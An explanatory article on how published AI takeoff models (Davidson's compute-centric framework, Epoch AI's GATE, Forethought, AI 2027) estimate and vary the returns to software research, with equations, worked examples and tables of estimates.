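# How published AI takeoff models make the returns to research change over time

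## What "returns to research" means in an AI takeoff model

An AI takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI improves as it takes over more of the work of improving AI. Its output is usually a length of time, such as the years between AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. That length depends heavily on the returns to research, meaning how much AI software improves when research effort grows.

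In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) restates his argument in terms of present-day AI. AI companies already use AI systems to write code and generate training data. If a later system could do every part of the research, a company could run many copies of it as researchers. Those copies would find better ways to build AI, which would give the company more or abler AI researchers on the same chips. "Software" here means everything other than more computing power that makes AI better: training algorithms, model structure, choice of data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools.

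Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, which counteracts the feedback loop. The loop can therefore accelerate progress or die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how growth changes over time. AI that is better at most tasks may be no better at the particular research tasks that hold progress back. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for the two possible outcomes. In a "foom", a given proportional improvement in software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research that AI then produces, so progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the improvement in research is less than proportional, so progress slows.

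### Putting a number on software

To simulate the loop, a modeller needs to express software as a quantity. Modellers usually use software efficiency, which is how much useful work AI gets out of a given amount of computing. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and it is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software, so the same chips would supply ten times the effective compute.

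These quantities grow so much that modellers count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. One OOM is about 3.3 doublings, and four OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes software gains, which raise the output of every chip already in place, from better chip designs, which help only chips that have yet to be made. Software progress can therefore take effect sooner, which is one reason to study the software loop on its own, with hardware held constant. This simplification reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number, although some improvements help only at certain scales of computing, and it leaves out the supply of good data.

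### The law of motion

Takeoff models mostly take their central equation from growth economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and economists have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount. For AI software it reads:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × E^λ

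S is software efficiency, and its growth rate is proportional, as in "60% a year". E is research input at a given moment, which might be measured in researchers, money or AI labour. The two exponents determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the constant θ (theta) sets only the overall pace.

Lambda (λ) measures how much research speeds up when more people or AIs work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. Modellers normally set it below 1 because parallel workers duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.3, doubling the research input raises the speed of progress by only 23%. The equation applies the same 23% to every doubling, however large the workforce already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological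 singularity* disputes this, arguing that more researchers help only as far as someone can split the work into useful pieces and combine the results, and that automation could produce a research workforce far larger than any we have data on.

Beta (β) describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find as software improves. With β at 0.15, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by about 10% if research input stays the same. *GATE* writes this exponent as φ (phi). It calls a positive value "fishing out", because the best ideas are found first, and a negative value "standing on shoulders", because earlier discoveries make later ones easier. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1, so a research staff of constant size keeps growth at a constant rate forever. When β is above zero, growth keeps slowing unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

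The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. Suppose research input and software both grow at steady rates. To keep the growth rate of S constant, the rise in E^λ must exactly offset the fall in S^(−β), so software must grow λ/β times as fast as research input. So r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient.

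That reading of r comes from steady growth, and growth in a takeoff is not steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as work still to be done. Applying r to a takeoff is valid as long as λ and β stay constant. Historical data cannot check that assumption, because research input would be growing many times faster than it ever has.

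### When the loop accelerates

Nothing so far involves AI doing the research. The simplest way to bring it in is to let research input be proportional to software. Epoch AI sets E = c × S, where c is the stock of computing power that runs the AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research labour. Putting this into the law of motion gives:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

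Each doubling of software now doubles the research labour, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r equals 1, software grows at a constant exponential rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

The length of each doubling shows the effect most plainly. In this equation every doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.3:

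| r | β | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the eleventh doubling, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 8.00 |

Ten doublings are about three OOMs. If the first doubling takes three months, the eleventh takes about one month when r is 2 and two years when r is 0.5. In the top row, each doubling is about a tenth shorter than the last, so an endless series of them fits into roughly two and a half years, at which point software efficiency is infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. No real technology can become infinitely efficient, so a model with r above 1 needs something to stop the explosion. Several of the published models include a ceiling on software efficiency.

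Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, and λ affects how sharply the pace changes. At λ = 0.3 the change is gentle. Even with r at 2.5, software has to double between five and six times before the pace of progress doubles.

The 0.3 comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and it already accounts for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power, which does not grow in this scenario. Forethought sets the penalty for crowding at 0.6 and then halves it, because it assumes that thinking and experiments each make up half of the research input. It applies the same discount to r. A modeller who ignores experiments will overstate the case for an explosion, as Epoch AI warns about its own simple version of the equation.

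Holding all computing power constant errs in the other direction, since a real company would keep buying chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a broader condition for explosive growth. In its model, advances in one field of research raise productivity in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. An r below 1 for software therefore rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but not one that also depends on better hardware and more research funding.

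The threshold of 1 also depends on the unit. It holds only if research labour is proportional to S, as it is when S measures the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. Much of the available data measures something else, such as the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Forethought counts any improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful as doubling the number of AI copies at work. By that count, it puts the doubling time of software at three months, compared with six for training efficiency. The same progress then amounts to twice as many doublings, so r is twice as high. A value of r is hard to interpret without its unit, especially as published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

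### Changes in r, changes in research input, and limits

People who discuss takeoff often say, ambiguously, that returns "diminish" or "improve" as AI advances. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find from the start, but r can still stay constant. A change in the pace of progress can come from at least three parts of the equation, with different consequences.

The value of r can itself change. In the example where r is 2, if β rises from 0.15 to 0.60, r drops to 0.5, and doublings that had been getting shorter start to get longer. Forethought's model includes a gradual version of this, in which r falls towards zero as software nears its ceiling.

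Suppose a company gets ten times as much research done at every level of software, while r stays the same. With λ at 0.3, progress immediately becomes about twice as fast. If r is 2, progress keeps accelerating from that higher speed. If r is 0.5, progress still slows down, and by the time software has improved by one OOM, it is back to its speed before the boost. A single boost, however large, cannot turn a slowdown into sustained acceleration. A boost that keeps growing as software improves can, even with r below 1, because research input then rises faster than software. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, could be a boost of this kind, and it is easy to mistake for an improvement in r.

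*GATE* multiplies the growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks to 0 as software approaches its maximum. The resulting slowdown doesn't depend on r. When the factor is one half, progress takes twice as long as it otherwise would, whether r is 2 or 0.5.

A slowdown in software efficiency gains might mean that r has fallen, that companies have cut back on research, or that a limit is near, and a chart of efficiency over time isn't enough to determine which. Data on research input over the same years would show whether companies had cut back. Distinguishing a falling r from an approaching limit is much harder, because both reduce the progress made with the same effort, so modellers have to choose between them largely on theoretical grounds.

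### Four models and what to ask of them

Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) simulates software research, hardware research and spending on AI together, while AI automates a growing share of the tasks in each. Automation raises research input, but the returns stay at the values Davidson fitted to past data. The gain from automating some tasks depends on how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do, and the limited computing power for experiments, hold back research.

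*GATE* uses the same law of motion, but its research input is money. Better AI enlarges the economy, and a larger economy can spend more on research. Because this feedback loop runs through investment, the simple test of whether r is above 1 does not directly apply. The model's results also depend on what determines research spending and how soon the ceiling factor starts to slow progress.

Forethought's model, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), starts when AI can fully automate AI research, a milestone called ASARA. It holds computing power constant and tracks only software progress. The questions for this model are how far away the ceiling on software is and why r should decline at the chosen rate as software approaches it. Davidson and Houlden say their rule for this decline could be wrong in either direction.

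*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone in AI capability to the next. It then shortens that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software research moves with AI's help than without it. The human-only times account for research getting harder. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by intuition. The next step is defined as twice the gap between an AI equal to a company's median researcher and one equal to its best, and they assume it takes twice as many doublings of cumulative research effort as that smaller gap. They don't set a value of r, but their estimates for the smaller gap imply one. A reader therefore has to check each step separately, along with the evidence for each multiplier. The successor model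 from AI Futures (2025) replaces the fixed milestones with a continuous simulation in which research taste rises as AI improves. Its fastest takeoffs usually depend on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, so the assumed rate of improvement in taste is the first number to check.

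## Estimating the returns a model starts with

Davidson's compute-centric framework and *GATE* both start with r at 1.25, and Forethought's model has a median of 1.2. Forethought's figure is close to the other two largely by coincidence. Davidson divided one growth rate by another and deliberately chose a slow figure for software. Forethought took an estimate for computer vision and applied five rough adjustments, two of them close to a factor of two. The figures also use different units, so they could all be correct without matching.

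Estimating the returns a model starts with requires data on how fast software improved and how fast research input grew over the same years. Good records of both exist for very few kinds of software.

### The 2024 estimates

Forethought builds on estimates of r that Erdil and colleagues made for five kinds of software, as do Eth and Davidson. Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers record how much each new version raises its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and they know how much the rating rises when the engine gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used this to convert each Elo gain into a gain in computing efficiency, with about 99 points equal to one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes.

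This gave them 255 data points over about a decade, enough to estimate λ and β separately. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence against an accelerating loop, and gives it more weight than the estimates for other software because the data are better.

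Erdil and colleagues also tried the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while testing grew by 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the other estimate. The method works well when software and research input have both grown at steady rates for a long time. But software with plenty of easy improvements left can improve faster than its steady rate for years, and the method then treats those early gains as if they would continue.

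For the other four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research input as the number of people who had published on each subject, according to the publications database OpenAlex.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
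| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

A single average can't determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues began with a wide spread of possible values, giving r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then used the observed growth to narrow it. All four median estimates of r are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers.

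The figure for computer vision, usually rounded to 1.4, became the starting point for later estimates about AI, but it is less certain than its range suggests. Erdil and colleagues set up the calculation so that software and research would typically grow together at steady rates, which pulls the estimate towards the result of dividing one growth rate by the other. For vision, that division gives 1.45, almost exactly their median. If division overstated r for vision by as much as it did for chess, the true value would be about 0.5, but a single average growth rate isn't enough to check whether it did.

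The count of researchers is another weak point. An r of 1.45 implies that the number of people publishing on vision with deep learning doubled about every 13 months. Growth was that fast partly because the field started tiny. A broader count, such as everyone working on computer vision, would probably have grown more slowly and so given a higher r. Erdil and colleagues had too little data to choose between these measures. They also point out that researchers may move into a field because it is progressing quickly, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

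The vision data are even less informative about λ, with a 90% range of 0.3 to 6. When software and research both grow steadily, any λ and β with the right ratio fit the data equally well. Modellers therefore have to get λ from another source or assume it, and Forethought assumes 0.6.

Even with these problems, returns in software look high compared with those in other research. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 for productivity in the US economy as a whole, compared with 0.32 from the earlier economists whose data they used. They also found only weak evidence in the US data that the number of researchers affected productivity at all.

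### The two models that start at 1.25

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson compared the growth of software with the growth of cumulative spending on software research. He assumed that software doubles every 2.5 years, or grows by about 28% a year. An r of 1.25 then implies that cumulative spending was growing by about 22% a year. Davidson calls his estimate of spending growth shaky.

Davidson deliberately chose a slow doubling time of 2.5 years. In most measurements that he knew of, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. He followed Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier framework for forecasting AI, in assuming slower progress for algorithms that could train artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. With the same growth in spending, a doubling time of two years would give an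 r of about 1.6, and one year would give 3.1.

There is a good case for using 2.5 instead. That value corresponds to software doubling every 15 months, which is within the measured range, while 1.25 requires a doubling time outside it. Davidson also uses a faster rate elsewhere in the same report, saying that software is already doubling roughly once a year when he estimates how soon AGI would lead to superintelligence. Language models have improved even faster, according to an estimate cited by Eth and Davidson that the computing needed to train them to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The language model estimate doesn't settle which value to use, because spending on these models may also have grown by much more than 22% a year, and r depends on the ratio of software's growth rate to spending's.

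The choice between 1.25 and 2.5 noticeably affects the forecast. Davidson ranks the returns to software research fourth among the inputs that affect takeoff speed. He estimates that a less cautious doubling time would bring AGI forward by two to five years and make takeoff faster.

When a boom begins, the growth rate of cumulative spending also rises more slowly than that of annual spending. In Davidson's example from hardware research, annual spending has been growing at 5% a year and suddenly starts to grow at 17%. Cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth, because so much of the total comes from earlier years. A modeller who multiplies r by the growth of annual spending will therefore make software progress speed up too soon.

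*GATE* starts with the same value, but this is only weak confirmation of Davidson's figure. Epoch AI developed *GATE*, wrote the code for Davidson's model and produced the 2024 estimates, so few independent researchers are working on this parameter.

### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 in March 2025, with high uncertainty. They started with the figure for computer vision and mentioned preliminary work at Epoch AI in which r for language models was at least as high. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for large problems had improved by 28% a year, while the numbers of US programmers and computer-science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. This estimate also uses the division method, so it could be far too high. Measures of training efficiency leave out improvements made after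 a model's main training and gains in what models can do, and Eth and Davidson thought each of these might double r.

Their range describes research done while computing power was growing quickly, and they warned that r might be significantly lower with hardware held constant. Five months later, Forethought estimated the size of that reduction, along with the increases. The last column of the table shows what Forethought's estimate would be without that reduction but with the other adjustments.

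| Adjustment | Multiply by | r so far | Final r without this adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | | 1.4 | |
| Better capabilities | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements after main training | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No growth in computing for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

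Forethought adjusts for capability because its unit is the equivalent number of AI copies. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model with the same chips, and a more capable researcher may be worth more than two ordinary ones. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought chose 2. Using 1.7 would make the final r almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 would make it 1.5.

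Companies also improve models after the main training run, through further training on particular tasks, better prompts, and programs that let a model use tools. Forethought raised r by 45% to account for these improvements. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that they were worth about as much each year as progress in training algorithms, which would justify doubling r. Forethought chose a smaller increase because these gains may run out unless the underlying model also improves.

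The next adjustment is for experiments. Growing computing power has let researchers run more tests of a given size each year, but in Forethought's scenario computing power doesn't grow. Forethought cut r by only a quarter. It argues that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have not been able to run more of these experiments. Work on models after their main training also depends less on large experiments.

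Larger computers have also helped by making new algorithms worth trying. Some improvements work only at a large scale, and the first researchers to reach that scale can find the easy ones. Forethought tried to remove this benefit from its estimate by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months by tracking the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which leaves out improvements that help only larger systems. Multiplying r by 9/16 lowers it from 3 to 1.7. This is the largest reduction in the chain, and it depends on a single comparison. OpenAI's study ended in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so some of the gap may not be due to scale.

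The last reduction accounts for progress made before AI can fully automate the research. Forethought assumes that software is about ten OOMs below its ceiling and that r falls by equal amounts to zero over that distance. Starting from an r of 1.7, each OOM lowers r by 0.17, and Forethought allows for three OOMs by 2030. If full automation came after only one OOM, r would still be about 1.5. The assumed distance is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, which puts the ceiling a median of 11 OOMs above the first fully automated system. Adding the three OOMs before that point brings the total distance to 14 OOMs, and r would then fall only to about 1.3 by the time of full automation.

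In its simulations, Forethought draws r uniformly on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. About 58% of the draws are above 1, which is the basis for Forethought's estimate that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial boost from automation. That probability reflects a judgement about how wide the range should be and was not estimated from a dataset. Carrying only the uncertainty in the vision estimate through the same adjustments would give a range of 0.7 to 2.1.

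Because the capability adjustment is so speculative, Forethought also estimated r using only the cost of running AI. It again started from 1.4 for training efficiency. Under Chinchilla scaling, a widely used rule for sizing language models, a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model between two and four times cheaper to run. That could cut r by as much as half, and Forethought settled on about 1. It then added savings from other techniques, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely and sending easy tasks to smaller models, which gave a range of 1 to 2. Forethought concluded that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability.

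This check is much less reassuring than it appears, because it leaves out all three reductions in the main estimate. The range of 1 to 2 corresponds to the 4 in the table above, which is the figure before Forethought allowed for fixed computing power and worsening returns. The same reductions would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. Some techniques for running models more efficiently may need few experiments, so the full reductions could be too large for them. Still, on Forethought's figures, acceleration seems to depend on AI becoming more capable as well as more efficient.

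### What each figure measures

| Estimate | r | Research input | Software output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | Tests run per day | Computing needed to play at a given strength |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | Number of published authors | Training efficiency |
| Davidson's framework, Open Philanthropy | 1.25 | Cumulative dollars | Effective compute from each physical FLOP |
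| *GATE* | 1.25 | Dollars | Effective compute from each physical FLOP |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 to 4 | Human research effort, with computing power growing | AI's total cognitive output |
| Forethought, main estimate | 1.2 | Cognitive labour, with computing power fixed | Equivalent parallel copies |
| Forethought, running costs only | 1 to 2 | Human researchers, with computing power growing | Copies that the same chips can run |

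Changing the unit of output can move an estimate across the threshold even when the research history behind it is the same. The computer vision estimate of 1.4, for example, measures training efficiency. If a company uses the efficiency gains only to run more copies, r is between 0.7 and 1.4 under the Chinchilla rule. If it uses them to train more capable models, r is 2.8 by Forethought's conversion.

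Some evidence supports the top of that lower range. Eth and Davidson note that in OpenAI's measurements of image-recognition systems, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. These rates are almost the same, although the measurements covered slightly different periods.

More efficient training adds to AI research only once a company uses it to build a better or smaller model. The figure for reinforcement learning is even less suited to a takeoff model, because it measures how much practice a system needs to learn a game. Epoch AI points out that an r above 1 for vision or reinforcement learning does not meet the condition for a software explosion in its simple model.

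The unit of input also affects the estimate. If researchers' salaries rise, doubling the budget buys less than twice as much research, so r per dollar is lower than r per researcher. The chess estimate counts tests, which use computing power as well as developers' ideas, so it measures the returns to experimentation as much as to thought. A modeller would need a correction like Forethought's to use it for a scenario in which the number of AI researchers grows but testing capacity stays fixed.

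### Language models and the allowance for experiments

None of the estimates above comes from a detailed record of research on language models, which are the most likely basis for automated AI research. Eth and Davidson cite an eight-month doubling time for language models' efficiency, but its 95% range is 5 to 14 months, so r could vary almost threefold even if everyone agreed on how fast research input had grown. Research input is even harder to estimate, because outsiders can't see how many people a company has working on its algorithms or how much computing power they use for experiments.

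A rough calculation shows what such data would need to include. Suppose a company's algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year, its computing power grows fourfold, and its research staff grows by 60%. Suppose also that computing power has a weight of 40% in research input and staff 60%. Research input then grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and r is 1.5. That value applies when staff and computing power grow together. If computing power stops growing, each doubling of staff produces only 0.6 of a doubling in research input, so r falls to 0.9. Counting capability gains as Forethought does would double that to 1.8. These inputs are all guesses, and modest changes to them can move r above or below 1.

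The same example casts doubt on Forethought's allowance for experiments. Ignoring computing power and dividing only by the growth in staff, as the vision estimate does with the number of authors, would give 2.7. The correct figure for staff alone is 0.9, a reduction of two-thirds, whereas Forethought reduces its estimate by a quarter at this step.

Forethought gives equal weight to thinking and experiments. With those weights, a reduction of a quarter is right only if useful computing power for experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. In the example, computing power grew about three times as fast as the number of researchers, so the reduction would be three-quarters and Forethought's final r would be 0.4, the bottom of the range it samples. Forethought argues that the experiments that matter are close to the size of the largest training runs. If so, their number has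 hardly grown and little or no reduction is needed. Forethought chose a quarter as a compromise between these views, and the final r is very sensitive to that choice.

Historical data give some support for a larger reduction. Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. It concludes that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

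Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from earlier systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small tests can be a good guide to large systems. If the computing power needed per experiment falls as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the two inputs grow together again, and r in the example would be 1.5 instead of 0.9, even before any allowance for capability. But Eth and Davidson accept that tests on small, old models may become less useful as the best models improve. If each new generation needs larger experiments, that growth could cancel the savings from better software.

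## Making returns fall as software nears a ceiling: GATE and Forethought

With r fixed at 1.2 and Forethought's other median inputs, software efficiency would become infinite about 11 months after AI took over AI research. A ceiling on efficiency prevents this. As software approaches the ceiling, *GATE* reduces the growth rate directly, while Forethought lowers r. Both measure the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold improvement reduces it by the same amount.

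### GATE's limiting factor

Some software cannot improve indefinitely. *GATE* gives the example of standard algorithms whose running time already grows as slowly with the size of the problem as theory allows. To represent such limits, it multiplies the usual law of motion by one more term:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (log Smax − log S) / (log Smax − log S₀)

I is yearly spending on software research, S₀ is software efficiency at the start of 2025, which equals 1, and Smax is the ceiling. The fraction at the end is the limiting factor, which falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches the ceiling. By default the ceiling is 10,000, or four OOMs above the start. When software is 100 times as efficient as at the start of 2025, it has covered half the logarithmic distance to the ceiling, so the growth rate is half what it would otherwise be, and at 1,000 times it is a quarter.

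In its documentation for the model, Epoch AI lists the returns to software research as 1.25 and explains that returns which stay above 1 lead to hyperbolic growth. But the limiting factor makes each further gain harder to achieve, just as a higher φ would, so the 1.25 figure doesn't mean that returns stay above 1 until software is close to the ceiling. We can calculate the size of this effect from the published equations.

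With the default values, φ is 0.112 (λ of 0.14 divided by 1.25), so a 1% gain in software efficiency lowers the growth rate by 0.112%. The gain also shrinks the limiting factor. The distance to the ceiling is 9.21 in natural logarithms, so the gain uses up about 0.109% of it and lowers the growth rate by the same percentage, for a total fall of 0.221%. Each extra 1% of spending raises the growth rate by 0.14%, so spending has to rise by 1.58% to keep software growing at the same rate. The effective return is 1 divided by 1.58, or 0.63.

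The general formula is:

effective r = λ / (φ + 1 / (ln Smax − ln S))

This value of 0.63 is calculated from the published equations, and Epoch AI does not report it. It applies at one level of software and keeps falling as software improves. With the default settings, it is 0.43 halfway to the ceiling and 0.26 three-quarters of the way there.

The limiting factor makes it far more expensive to sustain software growth. Without it, keeping growth at the initial 70% a year until software is 100 times as efficient would require research spending to rise 40-fold, from the default $5 billion a year to $200 billion. With it, spending would have to rise about 5,600-fold, to $28 trillion a year, or a quarter of present world output. At that level of efficiency, the limiting factor only halves the growth rate, but with λ at 0.14, doubling the rate again takes about 140 times the spending.

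### Why the small λ matters

The limiting factor would lower returns much less if λ were higher. To set λ, Epoch AI takes an estimate of about 0.4 from the chess engine Stockfish and multiplies it by 0.35 to allow for price effects. The 0.35 implies that doubling the research budget buys only 27% more research, because the extra spending also raises the price of research. The table shows effective returns at the start of the simulation with the ratio of λ to φ held at 1.25.

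| λ | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (default) | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 (no price effect) | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 1 (no crowding either) | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

Epoch AI considers ceilings from 100 to 10¹² plausible. With the default λ, effective returns start below 1 for every ceiling in that range. They would start above 1 only if the ceiling were more than 15 orders of magnitude away.

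*GATE* keeps λ at 0.14 throughout the simulation, but that value is easier to defend for the early years than for the later ones. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a sudden rise in spending would push up their pay. Once AI systems do most of the research, its price should depend more on the price of computing, and a rise in spending could push prices up by more or less than it would now.

The two published descriptions of the model also give different values for φ. The documentation's figures imply 0.112, but the technical paper for *GATE* divides 0.4 by 1.25 to get 0.32. With the paper's λ of 0.14, the ratio of λ to φ is 0.44, and effective returns start at 0.33. The paper's version makes sense if 1.25 is the return to research labour, which is what the historical estimates mostly measure. The return to a dollar is then lower because of the price effect. The documentation's version treats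 1.25 as the return to a dollar. Anyone reproducing the model's results needs to check which φ the code uses, since using 0.32 instead of 0.112 nearly halves the effective returns.

Hardware research follows the same rule. The documentation gives it returns of 5.2 and a ceiling five OOMs above the start, which imply effective returns of about 1.2. So the limiting factor cuts the stated returns to research by about half for software and three-quarters for hardware.

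### Low returns with explosive growth

Effective returns of 0.63 would make progress slow down in a model where research input grows only as fast as software. But in *GATE*, research spending can grow much faster than software. The model also includes ways to increase effective compute besides software research, such as buying more chips and designing better ones.

By default in Epoch AI's GATE model, AI that can do every task requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP of training, nearly 11 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start of the simulation. Software can supply at most four of those orders of magnitude. Most of the rest has to come from hardware, although the model also lets systems make up for some training by using more compute when they run.

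Growth in the simulations is still explosive. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The simulated economy invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than any real investment plan. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to come true, and they recommend using the model for qualitative lessons.

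The simulations do not produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it, in which AI improves rapidly while the wider economy changes little. Potlogea and Ho explain that software could improve by several OOMs in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year. This is partly because λ is small. For software to improve by two OOMs in the first year, research spending would have to reach at least 700,000 times its starting level, or about 30 times present world output. The lack of a software intelligence explosion in the simulations follows largely from treating money as the research input and giving it a low λ, so it is weak evidence against Forethought's scenario, where better software directly supplies more researchers on the same chips.

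Potlogea and Ho have heard objections from both sides. Sceptics point out that the model leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the need for robots to do manual work, and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers think its treatment of research is far too conservative. Potlogea and Ho take these opposing criticisms as support for a moderate position, in which explosive growth is neither certain nor close to impossible. But the criticisms concern different parts of the model, and errors in opposite directions may not cancel.

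Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praises the model for including physical limits and the bottlenecks that arise when AI can do some tasks but not others. His main objection is that the model holds constant how strongly unautomated tasks limit output. He expects the relationship between human and AI labour to change during the period the model covers, because AI that starts out doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile as a result. In a model where research spending comes out of economic output, such a change would also affect software progress, even if λ, φ and the ceiling stayed the same.

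A planner who maximises everyone's welfare makes all the decisions in the model, so Golub also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and the wider costs and benefits of research would alter investment. Potlogea and Ho found that an optional setting, in which companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, barely changed investment in the first year. Adding investors' doubts about how much AI can automate had a larger effect, and the two together lowered AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

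### Forethought's algorithm

Forethought simulates one doubling of software at a time. Its algorithm repeats four steps:

```
software = software × 2
time = time + doubling_time
doubling_time = doubling_time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))
r = r − starting_r / doublings_to_ceiling
```

Here p, which has a median of 0.3, is λ adjusted to allow for experiments. The third step is the standard law of motion for AI that does its own research. The fourth step subtracts the same amount from r after every doubling, so r reaches zero at the ceiling. Since p stays constant, β rises as r falls, which means improvements get harder to find at an increasing rate.

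To run the algorithm by hand, we need the length of the first doubling and the number of doublings to the ceiling. In Forethought's median case, full automation makes progress eight times faster, which cuts the doubling time from three months to about 11 days. The median distance to the ceiling is 11 years of AI progress at the recent pace. Software's four doublings a year are assumed to have supplied half of that progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings, and 11 years equals 88.

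With a starting r of 1.2, each doubling lowers r by 0.0136. In the first round, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. Since 2^(−0.05) = 0.966, the second doubling is 3.4% shorter than the first.

| Doublings completed | Share of the distance | r | Length of the next doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 1.19 | 11.0 days | 11 days |
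| 2 | 2% | 1.17 | 10.7 days | 22 days |
| 15 | 17% | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 5 months |
| 44 | 50% | 0.60 | 43 days | 19 months |
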